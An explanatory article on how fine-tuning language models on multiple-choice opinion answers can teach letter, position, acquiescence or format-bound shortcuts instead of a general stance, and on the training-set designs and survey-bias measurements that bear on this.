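# Answer-letter and format shortcuts in fine-tuning language models on multiple-choice opinions

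## What is a model trained to do when it is fine-tuned on opinion answers?

Answer-letter and format shortcuts are rules that a language model can learn when researchers train it on multiple-choice opinion questions. The researchers want the model to express certain opinions or reproduce those of certain people, but the correct output is usually one letter or number. A model can learn to produce the right symbol without changing what it would otherwise write about the subject. In experiments up to late 2026, some models trained on fixed answers also changed what they wrote in their own words, while others showed no visible change.

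### How an opinion becomes one token

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces such as a common word, a digit or part of a longer word ("umbrella" might split into "um" and "brella"). Given some text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To write an answer, the software picks the next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A single capital letter is normally one token, so answering with a letter takes one step.

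Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a target, the output that counts as correct. The training program computes the probability the model gave the target and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise it. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss. When one token is correct, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, and the loss approaches zero as the probability approaches 1.

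Two recent studies used different answer formats. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on answers to three large surveys, including the US General Social Survey. Their prompts describe a respondent, give a question with lettered options and ask for one letter. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, and asked for a whole number on a scale. A complete training example of each kind follows, condensed and with an illustrative respondent.

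| | Lettered question | Rating question |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | Woman of 52, Midwest, high school diploma, 1990s | Man of 68, Australia, Roman Catholic, traditional outlook |
| Question | Death penalty for murder | Is divorce justifiable? |
| Options | A) favor; B) oppose | 1 (never) to 10 (always) |
| Instruction | Reply with one letter | Reply with one whole number |
| **Target (the loss falls here)** | **A** | **3** |

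Everything above the last row is prompt. Skobelev and colleagues mask it, which means that the model reads those tokens but the loss ignores them. Strictly, their loss covers the letter and a marker that ends the answer. The marker is the same whatever the respondent thinks, so the letter is the only token that separates one opinion from another. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), on predicting how Germans vote, describes the same practice of computing the loss on the response alone. Under that rule the rating example comes down to the token 3. (An answer of 10 may take two tokens in some models.)

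Scales like the one in the right-hand column, whose numbers run in order from one extreme of opinion to the other, are often called Likert scales. The textbook example runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and researchers use the name loosely for other ordered ratings.

The divorce question appears in both studies. Skobelev and colleagues label the ten scale points with letters, from A for 1 to J for 10, so an answer of 3 in Ziaei's format is C in theirs. Training on the same opinion therefore raises the probability of different tokens in the two studies.

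Some researchers avoid symbols. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), the target is a single line containing the chosen answer word for word. The vote-choice study has eight answer categories, from the CDU/CSU to nonvoter, each starting with a different token. Such targets tie the loss to words that have meaning outside the questionnaire, but the model must still answer in one narrow form. Training typically makes only one pass through the data because, according to the paper, "formatting-focused tasks can overfit quickly".

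### One correct answer, or the spread of human answers

A target like A in the table is a hard label, which treats one token as right and all others as wrong. The alternative is to train on the whole distribution of human answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of a Pew Research Center question about what priority the federal government should give to more spending on education. In that poll, 53.8% of respondents chose A (a top priority), 34.0% B (important, but not top), 8.2% C (a lower priority) and 3.9% D (should not be done). The loss is then −Σ p(v) log q(v), where v runs over the valid letters, p(v) is the human share for a letter and q(v) is the probability the model gives it. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four letters would have a loss of about 1.39, while one that matched the public perfectly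 would have the lowest possible loss, about 1.03. Jo notes that the task is comparatively easy because the model has only the next token to predict.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to build the training target. The first keeps only the most popular option, giving a single hard label even when opinion is divided. The second copies each question many times, with answers in proportion to their frequency. The third, which the paper adopts and which matched human answers best, trains on the percentages directly. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. In the direction used there, it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so it updates the parameters in the same way. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*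 (2025) uses the divergence in the opposite direction, which more heavily penalizes probability placed on answers that people rarely give. Its option labels are scores, such as 1 to 5, and the loss is again computed only on those label tokens.

Training on individual respondents falls between the two. Each example has a hard label, but respondents with the same description disagree, and a model gets its lowest average loss by matching their shares. Hard labels are purest when an experimenter wants one particular view and marks the same answer as correct every time, which pushes the probability of one symbol toward 1. This target is easier to meet with a crude rule than percentages are, because a rule that always favors the same letter cannot reproduce percentages that change from question to question. Training on percentages still does not guarantee that a model avoids shortcuts, because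 the percentages are attached to letters.

### Why anyone trains a model this way

Most of this work aims to simulate survey respondents. Surveys cost a lot, and Suh and colleagues want models that help with pilot tests, finding groups to sample more heavily, and trying out an analysis before the real survey goes out. They do not propose replacing human respondents. They assembled 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a population group and its answers. Data sets differ a good deal in how many questions they contain. Ziaei drew up to 100,000 training examples from only 15.

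Others study how a model's opinions are related to each other. Jo trains a model on some political questions and asks whether it becomes more representative on topics left out of the training.

The most ambitious aim is to change the model's own preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) show a model two possible states of the world, labeled A and B, and ask which it would prefer. For training targets, they have another model answer each question as six citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data, and count the votes. They fine-tune Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,196 such questions. The loss on these questions is cross-entropy on the single token A or B, with the vote shares as targets. A second loss term, computed on ordinary text, keeps the model's internal activity close to what it was before fine-tuning. They call the method utility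 control and describe its aim as reshaping "the underlying preference structures" behind a model's behavior.

The first and last of these aims, simulation and utility control, require the model to learn different things. A simulator should favor the death penalty when it plays one respondent and oppose it when it plays another, so it has to learn which opinions go with which respondents. In work on utility control, the prompt describes no respondent, and the answers are interpreted as the model's own. In both cases, the claim about what the model learns goes well beyond the one token on which the loss was computed.

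### Two readings of a successful run, and a third between them

Suppose the loss drops during training and the model gives the wanted answers even on questions that were not in the training set. The model may have taken on a stance, meaning a position on the issue that it can express in different wordings and formats, or it may only have learned which symbol to output.

The loss does not distinguish between the two routes, because it depends only on the probability of the correct token, and both routes can raise that equally. At each step, training pushes a token's logit in proportion to the target probability minus the model's current probability. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and A is correct, A's logit gets an upward push of 0.4. Backpropagation then adjusts every parameter that contributed to the logit, whether the parameter responds to the word "favor", the first position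 in the list or the letter A. Which of these the model comes to rely on depends on what the training examples have in common and what the model could already do.

In machine learning, the second reading is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new pictures with the same layout, but it falls to random guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it learned their location and ignored their shape. Real systems have also learned shortcuts. One classifier that detected pneumonia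 on X-ray scans had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how widely they work. Some rules do not fit even the training data, while others fit it but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is overfitting. Shortcuts also work on new examples of the same kind and fail only when the test data differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works in all these cases. At least three rules fit the stars and moons (shape, location and the number of white pixels), and testing on similar pictures cannot distinguish them. In opinion training, the counterpart of similar pictures is new questions in the old format. Geirhos and colleagues would call a memorized pairing of question and letter overfitting, but it makes sense to count it as a shortcut here too, because it also yields the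 right training answer without depending on the stance.

Opinion questions allow an intermediate case that the stars and moons example does not show. A model may learn a format-bound stance, which means it responds to what the options say, but only when asked in the trained format. Suppose models are trained to favor the death penalty on questions where "favor" is option A. If the options are then swapped, a model that has learned the letter still answers A, which now means "oppose", while a model with either a format-bound or a general stance answers B. If the models are asked to write a paragraph on capital punishment without any options, the first two write the same as they did before training. The model with a general stance now writes a paragraph that leans in favor, and its rating on a five-point scale does too.

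All three descriptions concern outputs. Here, a model has a stance if its answers agree in content across wordings and formats, and training gave it that stance if the pattern was absent or weaker before. These definitions don't require settling whether the model believes anything. Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and many researchers doubt it, but researchers on both sides can agree on which position a model's paragraph takes. One training run can also combine the three cases. It may make the letter A somewhat more likely everywhere, make "favor" more likely in lettered questions, and slightly change the free text. It is then useful to ask how much of the total change each effect accounts for.

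### What a changed score can mean

Suppose a model chose "favor" on a death penalty question 50% of the time before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards. It could have learned to pick an answer letter, to favor the death penalty only in multiple-choice questions, or to favor it generally. If it learned the letter, reversing the options would produce 90% "oppose", and neither result would measure a view on the death penalty. If it learned a stance limited to the multiple-choice format, it would still choose "favor" 90% of the time after the reversal, but its help with a student's essay would not change. Most readers will take the increase as a changed opinion that also affects essay help and voting advice, which is correct only if the model learned a general stance.

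The mistake is easy to make because researchers commonly compute such scores from the same token that training adjusted. Skobelev and colleagues, for example, take only the logits of the option letters and convert them to probabilities that add up to 1. They point out that the result is not the model's full next-token distribution. The calculation leaves out any probability the model gives to a refusal, a qualification or a sentence of its own.

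How much it matters that a model's stance is tied to the answer format depends on how the model will be used. Geirhos and colleagues remark that which rule counts as intended depends on the observer. A format-bound stance is acceptable to a pollster who will only ask a simulator lettered questions, provided the simulator follows the content of the options when their order changes. It is not enough for someone who wants to remove a political slant from a chatbot, because people mostly talk to chatbots in sentences.

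## Which shortcuts can fit the training answers without a change of stance?

A model can match a set of opinion answers without learning the opinion, for example by always answering A. It could also rely on the order of the options, the topic, the length or forcefulness of the wording, or, when the item has a scale, which end an option is on. Any such rule lowers the loss if it happens to pick the answers that express the target stance.

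### The candidate rules

A label preference raises the probability of one option label, such as A, on every question, as if a constant were added to that token's logit. A position preference favors a place in the list, such as the first or the last, whatever label appears there. On most questionnaires the two give identical answers, because A always comes first. *PageRecall* (2026) describes such a case in a system that answers questions from scientific literature. Over 50 questions the system chose A 8 times, B 8, C 12 and D 22, although the right answers were probably spread about evenly. D was always the last option, so the counts fit either preference. Asking each question in three arrangements, with the option texts moved between the letters, and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. This did not show which preference the system had, because D was still last every time.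 A list with its letters out of order, such as C, A, D, B, would distinguish the two preferences.

Such a preference can be partial. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question that asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, what type of energy a radiator gives off. The model answered A in all four arrangements of the options, so it was right only when A was "heat". In the other three, it still gave "heat" 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability. The content influenced the model, but its preference for A was stronger.

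On a rating scale, a model can learn to prefer one end, such as always answering 5. It can also learn to agree with every statement. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to models. The two rules coincide as long as 5 means "strongly agree". Some models lean strongly toward yes and others toward no, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), so the same training set may reinforce one model's existing habit and work against another's. A third possible shortcut is to choose either end point and avoid the middle. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, which covers response styles in human surveys, treats extreme responding as a separate style and measures it by the share of end-point answers.

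A model can also learn to give a fixed answer whenever a topic word appears, such as A for "death penalty". *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) shows a similar shortcut in text classification. When most training texts about food were labeled as positive in sentiment, fine-tuned models wrongly labeled other texts about food as positive. In opinion training, balancing the letter counts does not rule out this shortcut. If the target is A on 50 death penalty items and B on 50 gun control items, the two letters are equally common, but the topic alone is enough to predict every answer.

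A model can also fit the training answers by using surface features of the options, such as length, strong wording or a telltale phrase. Language models tend to favor shorter options, according to *SCOPE* (2025). Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, cite reading tests in which "All above choices are correct" was often the right answer. Models fine-tuned on those tests kept choosing it when it was wrong.

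In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options, it got 39% right, against 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it got 41%, against 10% for guessing and 23% for the same model before this training. Filtering a test can miss these shortcuts. Researchers selected GoldenSwag, a subset of the HellaSwag test, because models prompted without the question, and without fine-tuning, do worse on it. After fine-tuning, the model got 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag, also without the question.

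A language model wrote MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make the problem worse. An experimenter who has a model write the target opinion in careful, qualified sentences and the alternatives in blunt ones would create a similar surface cue. But unlike an exam answer, an option such as "The death penalty should end" expresses a stance by itself, so picking it without seeing the question doesn't necessarily mean the model relied on a surface feature.

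When a prompt includes a respondent's earlier answers, a model can also learn to continue their pattern. In a survey prompt where the earlier answers are all 4, for example, repeating the last number would be a good rule. The best-studied case is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama that its developers fine-tuned on more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Liu and Ding tested it on four tasks after deleting everything except the letters people had chosen. On two of them, it still predicted the next choice better than specialized cognitive models. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* likewise attributes much of the model's advantage to dependencies between successive choices. However, Centaur did best with the full text, so it also used information about the tasks. An outside researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really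 simulate human thinking?* said that four tasks do not refute the wider program but are enough to shift the burden of proof.

### A stance that stays inside the questionnaire

The format-bound stance differs from all these rules because it depends on the content of the options. Moving the target option to D, relabeling the list or reversing the scale does not raise its loss, so reshuffling the training items cannot remove it.

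The program computes the loss only where a list of options or a scale has just appeared, so a parameter change that acts only in that setting reduces the loss as much as one that also changes essays and conversations. The utility control method of Mazeika and colleagues may even favor the narrower change, because its second loss term penalizes shifts in the model's internal activity on ordinary text.

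Something similar happens with factual questions. Chandak and colleagues show an MMLU-Pro question that DeepSeek v3 answered correctly with the options listed but incorrectly without them.

### One hundred items with 70 targets under A

A hypothetical training set of 100 items with four options each illustrates how much a model can gain from preferring one answer label. The option that expresses the target stance is labeled A in 70 items and B, C and D in 10 items each.

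A model that gives each of the four answer letters a probability of 0.25 has a loss of −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A label-only rule ignores the question and the options, so it must use the same four probabilities on every item. Its loss is lowest when those probabilities match how often each letter is the target, here 0.7 for A and 0.1 for each of the others. The loss is then −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 on each A item and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 on each of the other items, for an average of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 2.30 ≈ 0.94.

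The next table compares this rule with three others. Its last column gives the loss of the same fixed probabilities after an even shuffle puts 25 targets under each letter.

| Rule | Loss, 70 targets under A | Loss after an even shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Guess evenly | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Best label-only rule for the original set (0.7 on A, 0.1 on each other letter) | 0.94 | 1.82 |
| Near-certain A (0.97 on A, 0.01 on each other letter) | 1.40 | 3.46 |
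| Follow the content (0.97 on the target option) | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A model that is nearly certain of A gets 70% of the items right but still has a slightly higher loss than one that guesses evenly, because cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily. Training on this set therefore favors a moderate lean toward A over near-certainty. After the shuffle, a label-only rule can do no better than give each letter a probability of 0.25, which brings the loss back to 1.39, the loss from guessing evenly. A position-only rule does no better, since the letters still run in order.

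Training continues after the loss reaches 0.94. When A's probability is 0.7, the gap to the target pushes A's logit up by 0.3 in each of the 70 items where A is the target and down by 0.7 in each of the other 30. Both sums are 21, so they cancel, but the pushes toward the content do not. If a single weight in the model raised the logit of whichever letter carries the target stance, the 70 items would push that weight up by 0.3 each and the other 30 by 0.9 each. The total would be 48, compared with 75 in a model that still guessed evenly, so the lean toward A weakens the pull toward reading the options by about a third. If all 100 targets were under A, a label preference alone could bring the loss close to zero, and the pull toward the content would almost disappear.

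The shuffle has to spread the target options evenly across the letters within each topic, or the topic word may still predict the letter. It also helps to show each item in several orders, because a large model can memorize 100 pairs of question and letter if every item keeps one order throughout training. Once each question's target appears equally often under every letter, the question alone no longer predicts the letter. The model could still memorize the text of each target option, and shuffling doesn't remove the surface features of that text.

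### Ratings where every target is 5

Researchers can't shuffle a rating scale in the same way, because its points have a natural order, so they have to change the statements instead. For example, a training set might contain 100 statements that all support the death penalty, such as "The death penalty is a just punishment for murder", with a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and a target of 5 every time. Always answering 5 fits these targets perfectly and can bring the loss close to zero, while giving each of the five points equal probability gives a loss of 1.61. Choosing the last position, agreeing with every statement, and answering 5 whenever the death penalty comes up all fit equally well.

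The standard remedy in psychology is the reverse-keyed item, a statement that someone who holds the stance should disagree with. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (Elek, Cígler and colleagues, 2025) traces it to an early recommendation that half of a scale's items should refer to the opposite pole. A person with a strong attitude then agrees with half of the statements and disagrees with the other half, which exposes anyone who agrees with everything.

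If 50 of the 100 statements become "The death penalty is an unjust punishment for murder", their target becomes 1, and "always answer 5" is wrong half of the time. The best rule that ignores the statements gives 1 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69. This is still far below the loss of 1.61 from giving all five answers equal probability. Extreme responding alone accounts for the difference, because every target is an end point of the scale. Only items with targets in the middle of the scale would reduce this gain.

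Reversing the statements weakens both "answer 5" and "always agree", but it doesn't separate them. For that, the meaning of the numbers has to change too. Elek and colleagues mention a reversed response scale as a rare form of reverse keying. Crossing it with the wording gives four kinds of item:

| Statement calls the death penalty | Meaning of 5 | Target | "Answer 5" | "Agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
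| just | strongly agree | 5 | right | right |
| unjust | strongly agree | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| just | strongly disagree | 1 | wrong | right |
| unjust | strongly disagree | 5 | right | wrong |

With equal numbers of each kind of item, each rule is right half the time, and the two rules fail on different items. Listing the numbers from 5 down to 1 in some items would also mean that the token 5 is not always last in the list.

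How the writer reverses a statement also matters. Elek and colleagues distinguish negation ("I am not tall") from antonyms ("I am short") and note that the two can be combined ("I am not short"). If every reversed item contains "not", the model can learn to answer 1 when it sees "not" and 5 otherwise, so reverse keying has replaced one shortcut with another. Using all four forms prevents this. For the death penalty, they are "just", "not just", "unjust" and "not unjust", with targets of 5, 1, 1 and 5 on the normal scale. "Not" and "unjust" each appear once with 1 and once with 5, so neither word alone predicts the answer. The model has to combine them, which is at least part of reading the sentence.

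Reverse keying has limits even with people. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on a short personality questionnaire, argues that balanced wording cannot remove acquiescence completely. That would require both kinds of statement to prompt acquiescence equally, and acquiescence to work the same way with and without a negation. Elek and colleagues add the logical problem that a person of average height can consistently reject both "I am tall" and "I am short". Similarly, someone who thinks court sentences are about right will reject both "Courts are too harsh" and "Courts are too lenient". An experimenter training a strong stance can usually change a 5 to a 1 when the statement is reversed, but doing this for a moderate stance would teach answers that no moderate person gives.

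### Which rules each training set leaves tied

A format-bound stance, a general stance, and memorizing the right option or rating for each item all fit every training set described so far. The table lists the other rules that can reach a loss near zero.

| Training set | Other rules that fit |
|---|---|
| Lettered items, target always A | label A; first position; topic word to A; any surface feature that all target options share |
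| Lettered items, 70 targets under A | topic word to letter, if the letter varies only between topics; a shared surface feature (label or position alone stops at 0.94) |
| Lettered items, each shown in evenly balanced orders | a shared surface feature |
| Ratings, target always 5 | answer 5; last position; always agree; topic word to 5 |
| Ratings, half reversed with "not" | "not" to 1, otherwise 5 |
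| Ratings, all four wordings, scale in both directions | a lookup of "not" and "unjust" together with the scale's direction |

Rules in the same row give the targets the same probabilities, so they have the same loss and the training answers can't distinguish them. Adding more items of the same kind does not help. Better-designed sets leave fewer rules that fit, but even in the last row the two kinds of stance have the same loss. Only answers outside the trained format can separate them.

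In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples that fit two rules equally well. Each of the 200 arithmetic examples had two inputs, and the answer was always both the first input plus 2 and the second input minus 2. They then tested the model on inputs for which the rules give different answers, such as 17 and 5, where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. In another version of the training, they added loss terms based on written descriptions of the intended and unintended rules. The model then followed the intended rule 96% to 100% of the time, even though the tests did not include the descriptions. Because both versions used the same examples, the information that favored the intended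 rule came from outside them.

### Why a model may not learn a rule that fits

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a model can still be more likely to learn one than another. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) studied this in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, using BERT and RoBERTa, two earlier language models that needed fine-tuning before they could answer questions. In one task, the model had to find the answer in a passage. Every training question could be answered in three crude ways: look in the first sentence, look in the sentence most similar to the question, or pick the only phrase of the right type, such as the only date. The researchers then tested the models on questions where only one of these worked. The models did best where looking in the first sentence worked, and this lead appeared within the first several hundred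 training steps. They had also partly learned the other two rules.

Shinoda and colleagues compared two cues that models can use to answer multiple-choice questions. One was a particular word whose presence in an option predicted whether the option was right. In RACE, a set of English exam questions, that word was "and", though "may" and "might" also ranked high. The other was lexical overlap, where the right option shared the most words with the passage and question. The models relied more on overlap early in training and more on the word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a model needs hundreds of steps to learn that a certain word goes with right answers, whereas its architecture may make comparing words easy from the start. So the rule a model uses can also depend on when training stops.

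They also measured how much each cue simplified the task by training BERT on growing portions of the data and adding up its errors on each next portion. On RACE, the total was 0.52 kilobits when the word cue worked and 4.16 when overlap did. Cues that were easier to learn were also easier to remove. The models scored equally well with and without the word cue once 80% of the training questions contradicted it, whereas overlap required 90%. Earlier work they cite on grammar tasks found the opposite, that cues need more counterexamples when they are easier to extract, so this relation may not hold in general.

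These results are now mainly of historical interest. In the experiments, "position" meant a place in the passage, and none of them tested a preference for an answer letter. BERT also had to learn how to answer questions, while a current chat model can already identify the option that favors the death penalty. Opinion training only has to teach it which option to choose, which may make a rule based on content about as easy to learn as a preference for A.

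Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, one feature was right 90% of the time and another 85%. When they made the weaker feature's signal 64 times as strong, the networks relied on it more than the best statistical classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, and adding layers to a network increased it. These networks were small, but the distinction applies here too. In the set with 70 targets under A, the letter is much less predictive than the stance, but a model might still use the letter first if it is more available.

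Language models sometimes use meaning more readily than surface features. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two versions of GPT-3 prompts with 16 labeled examples. In one experiment, all the positive reviews were about movies and all the negative ones about restaurants. When the models then labeled positive restaurant reviews, they mostly went by sentiment rather than topic. They also preferred sentiment to length and punctuation. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow cues such as word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions went by meaning. Si and colleagues did not change the models' parameters, so their results describe which features a model uses most readily before it is fine-tuned on such examples. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with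 words such as "negative" and "positive" moved the models toward the matching feature, sometimes more than adding examples that only that feature could explain. This suggests that a target such as "favor" may encourage a content rule more than the letter A does.

Fine-tuning experiments with imperfect cues give mixed results. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared training sets in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a misleading regularity, and found that the higher share often, but not always, made models worse. In a medical test by Gao and colleagues, some training cases contained an early suggestion, which named the right diagnosis 70% of the time, the same share as A in the invented set. The fine-tuned model chose the right diagnosis in 65.8% of new cases without a suggestion and in 37.0% of those with a wrong one. Part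 of that drop may have existed before fine-tuning, since a wrong hint can also mislead a model that has not been fine-tuned. The model still got more than a third of the misleading cases right, so it did not copy the suggestion every time.

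## How far do labels, order and wording move survey answers before any opinion training?

Language models change their answers to survey questions when someone reorders or relabels the options or rewords the question, even without fine-tuning on opinions. If a fine-tuned model changes its answer when the options are reversed, the cause may predate the fine-tuning. An "untrained" model here means one without opinion training, though it has still learned from a large body of text and usually from examples of following instructions.

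The best-known measurements are from 2023 and 2024 and cover models that are now outdated. In several current models, option order has little effect on average, but answers still differ between formats.

### Letters and places in the list

A model may favor an answer for its label (token bias) or its position in the list (position bias). Researchers call the two together selection bias. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in 20 models, using knowledge questions because the bias is easier to see when there is a right answer. Llama-30B, an early open model from Meta, scored 53.1% on the MMLU exam questions in their original order. Its accuracy rose to 68.2% when every right answer was moved to A and fell to 41.2% when every right answer was moved to D. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo scored 74.2% with the right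 answers at C and 60.9% with them at D.

To measure the bias, they calculated the model's accuracy separately for each correct answer letter and took the standard deviation, which is zero if the model does equally well under every letter. They then scrambled the letters, which leaves only token bias, and separately removed them, which leaves only position bias. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5-turbo, in percentage points.

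| Labels | MMLU | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Same letters, scrambled | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| No labels | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In this model, most of the imbalance came from the letters. Removing the labels also reduced the imbalance in most of the other models, but the remaining position bias was slight in Llama-13B and pronounced in Llama-30B. In two Llama 2 models, the imbalance on MMLU and ARC grew slightly, perhaps because the letter and position biases had partly canceled each other. The comparison is imperfect because a model without labels has to produce a whole option instead of a letter.

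Models from the same family, trained on the same data, favored different letters, so one model's bias is a poor predictor of another's. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled did not reduce the bias, and asking it to reason first reduced it little, if at all. The bias mainly affected questions where a model was unsure of the answer. Opinion questions have no right answer that would lead the model to favor one option, so a letter preference may influence those answers even more.

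### When the order of a survey's options changes

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tests 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's annual survey. The questions cover facts such as a person's sex, income and health insurance. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the option letters, as Skobelev and colleagues do, then computed an order-averaged probability, which is the average probability of an option's content over different orders of the options.

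One of their examples asks whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. When "yes" is option A, the model gives A a probability of 82% and B 11%. When "no" is option A, it gives A 80% and B 15%. After rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 100%, "yes" gets 88% in the first order and 16% in the second, or 52% on average.

A formula from Zheng and colleagues separates the model's preference for a letter from its preference for the content behind it. It treats the probability of a letter as proportional to the product of the two. With two options, the odds of A against B are a letter factor multiplied by a content factor when "yes" is A, and the letter factor divided by the content factor when "no" is A. The odds are 7.5 in the first order and 5.3 in the second. The letter factor is their geometric mean, 6.3, which leaves a content factor of about 1.2 in favor of "yes", so the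 apparently confident "yes" in the first order was almost entirely a preference for A.

All 43 models leaned toward A, most strongly those with a few billion parameters or fewer, and the lean persisted when A no longer came first in the list. When answers were averaged over different option orders, the base models, which have only learned to continue text, gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question. Instruction-tuned models, which have also learned to follow requests, varied more from question to question, but even their answers were closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but only 6 of its 25 answers were closer to the census than to an even split.

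The models may still have known something about Americans. The questions ask about "this person" without describing anyone, so the prompt gives little reason to prefer one answer. A 50% average across answer orders can also come from two confident, opposite answers, as in the birth example. But the finding does undermine a common way of comparing models with social groups, because a model that spreads its answers evenly will seem to agree most with groups whose own members are evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too.

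More recent tests often find weaker order effects. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small effects of order and labels across six models. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which moved by up to 23.3 percentage points toward the last option on yes/no questions, but by up to 15.8 points toward the first when it restated its view openly. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" changed the main aggregate score only from 0.570 to 0.584.

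Rearranging the options can change a model's answers to individual questions while barely changing the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test for social bias in which one of three options is "unknown". Using a single arrangement of the options instead of all three changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when the options were rearranged.

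Current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still show the strong leanings toward "yes" or "no" reported in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. *GYROval* (2026) reviews earlier work on option order and concludes that researchers have established that the bias is large but disagree about its direction. None of these papers repeats the census experiment, so they don't show whether current models would still give nearly even answers to it.

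### Wording, scales and scrambled letters

Human survey answers also depend on how a question is asked. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested whether models react in the same ways. They built 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew Research Center surveys and sampled 50 answers to each version from nine models. Some pairs differed in a way known to affect people, such as reversed options or a leading question ("Wouldn't you agree that..."). Others differed only in noise that people can ignore, such as typos.

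The table shows three of the nine models, with all figures in percentage points. In the first three rows, a positive number means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's do. The last row shows the change in how often the model chose the first option after the researchers scrambled letters inside the words, which should make no difference. An asterisk marks figures that do not differ significantly from zero.

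| Change to the question | Llama 2 13B, base | Llama 2 13B, chat | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options reversed | +45.8 | −9.3 | −2.7* |
| Leading question | −11.9 | +1.9* | +5.5 |
| "Allow" replaced by "forbid" | −55.1 | −7.3* | +25.3 |
| Letters scrambled | −5.8 | −11.5 | −28.7 |

The third row is the share answering "no" to whether something should be allowed, minus the share answering "yes" to whether it should be forbidden. A model that always picked the first option, "yes", would score −100. The base model's −55.1 therefore fits a habit of choosing A, or of saying yes, better than it fits any view on what should be legal. The two habits can't be told apart here because "yes" is always A.

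Scrambled letters moved GPT-3.5-turbo's answers about five times as much as the leading question did. Noise also tended to affect the Llama 2 chat models more than their base versions. Tjuatja and colleagues found 27 cases in which both versions reacted significantly, and the chat model reacted more strongly in 21 of them. Adding or removing the middle option on a rating scale shifted GPT-3.5-turbo's answers by 25 points on the researchers' measure.

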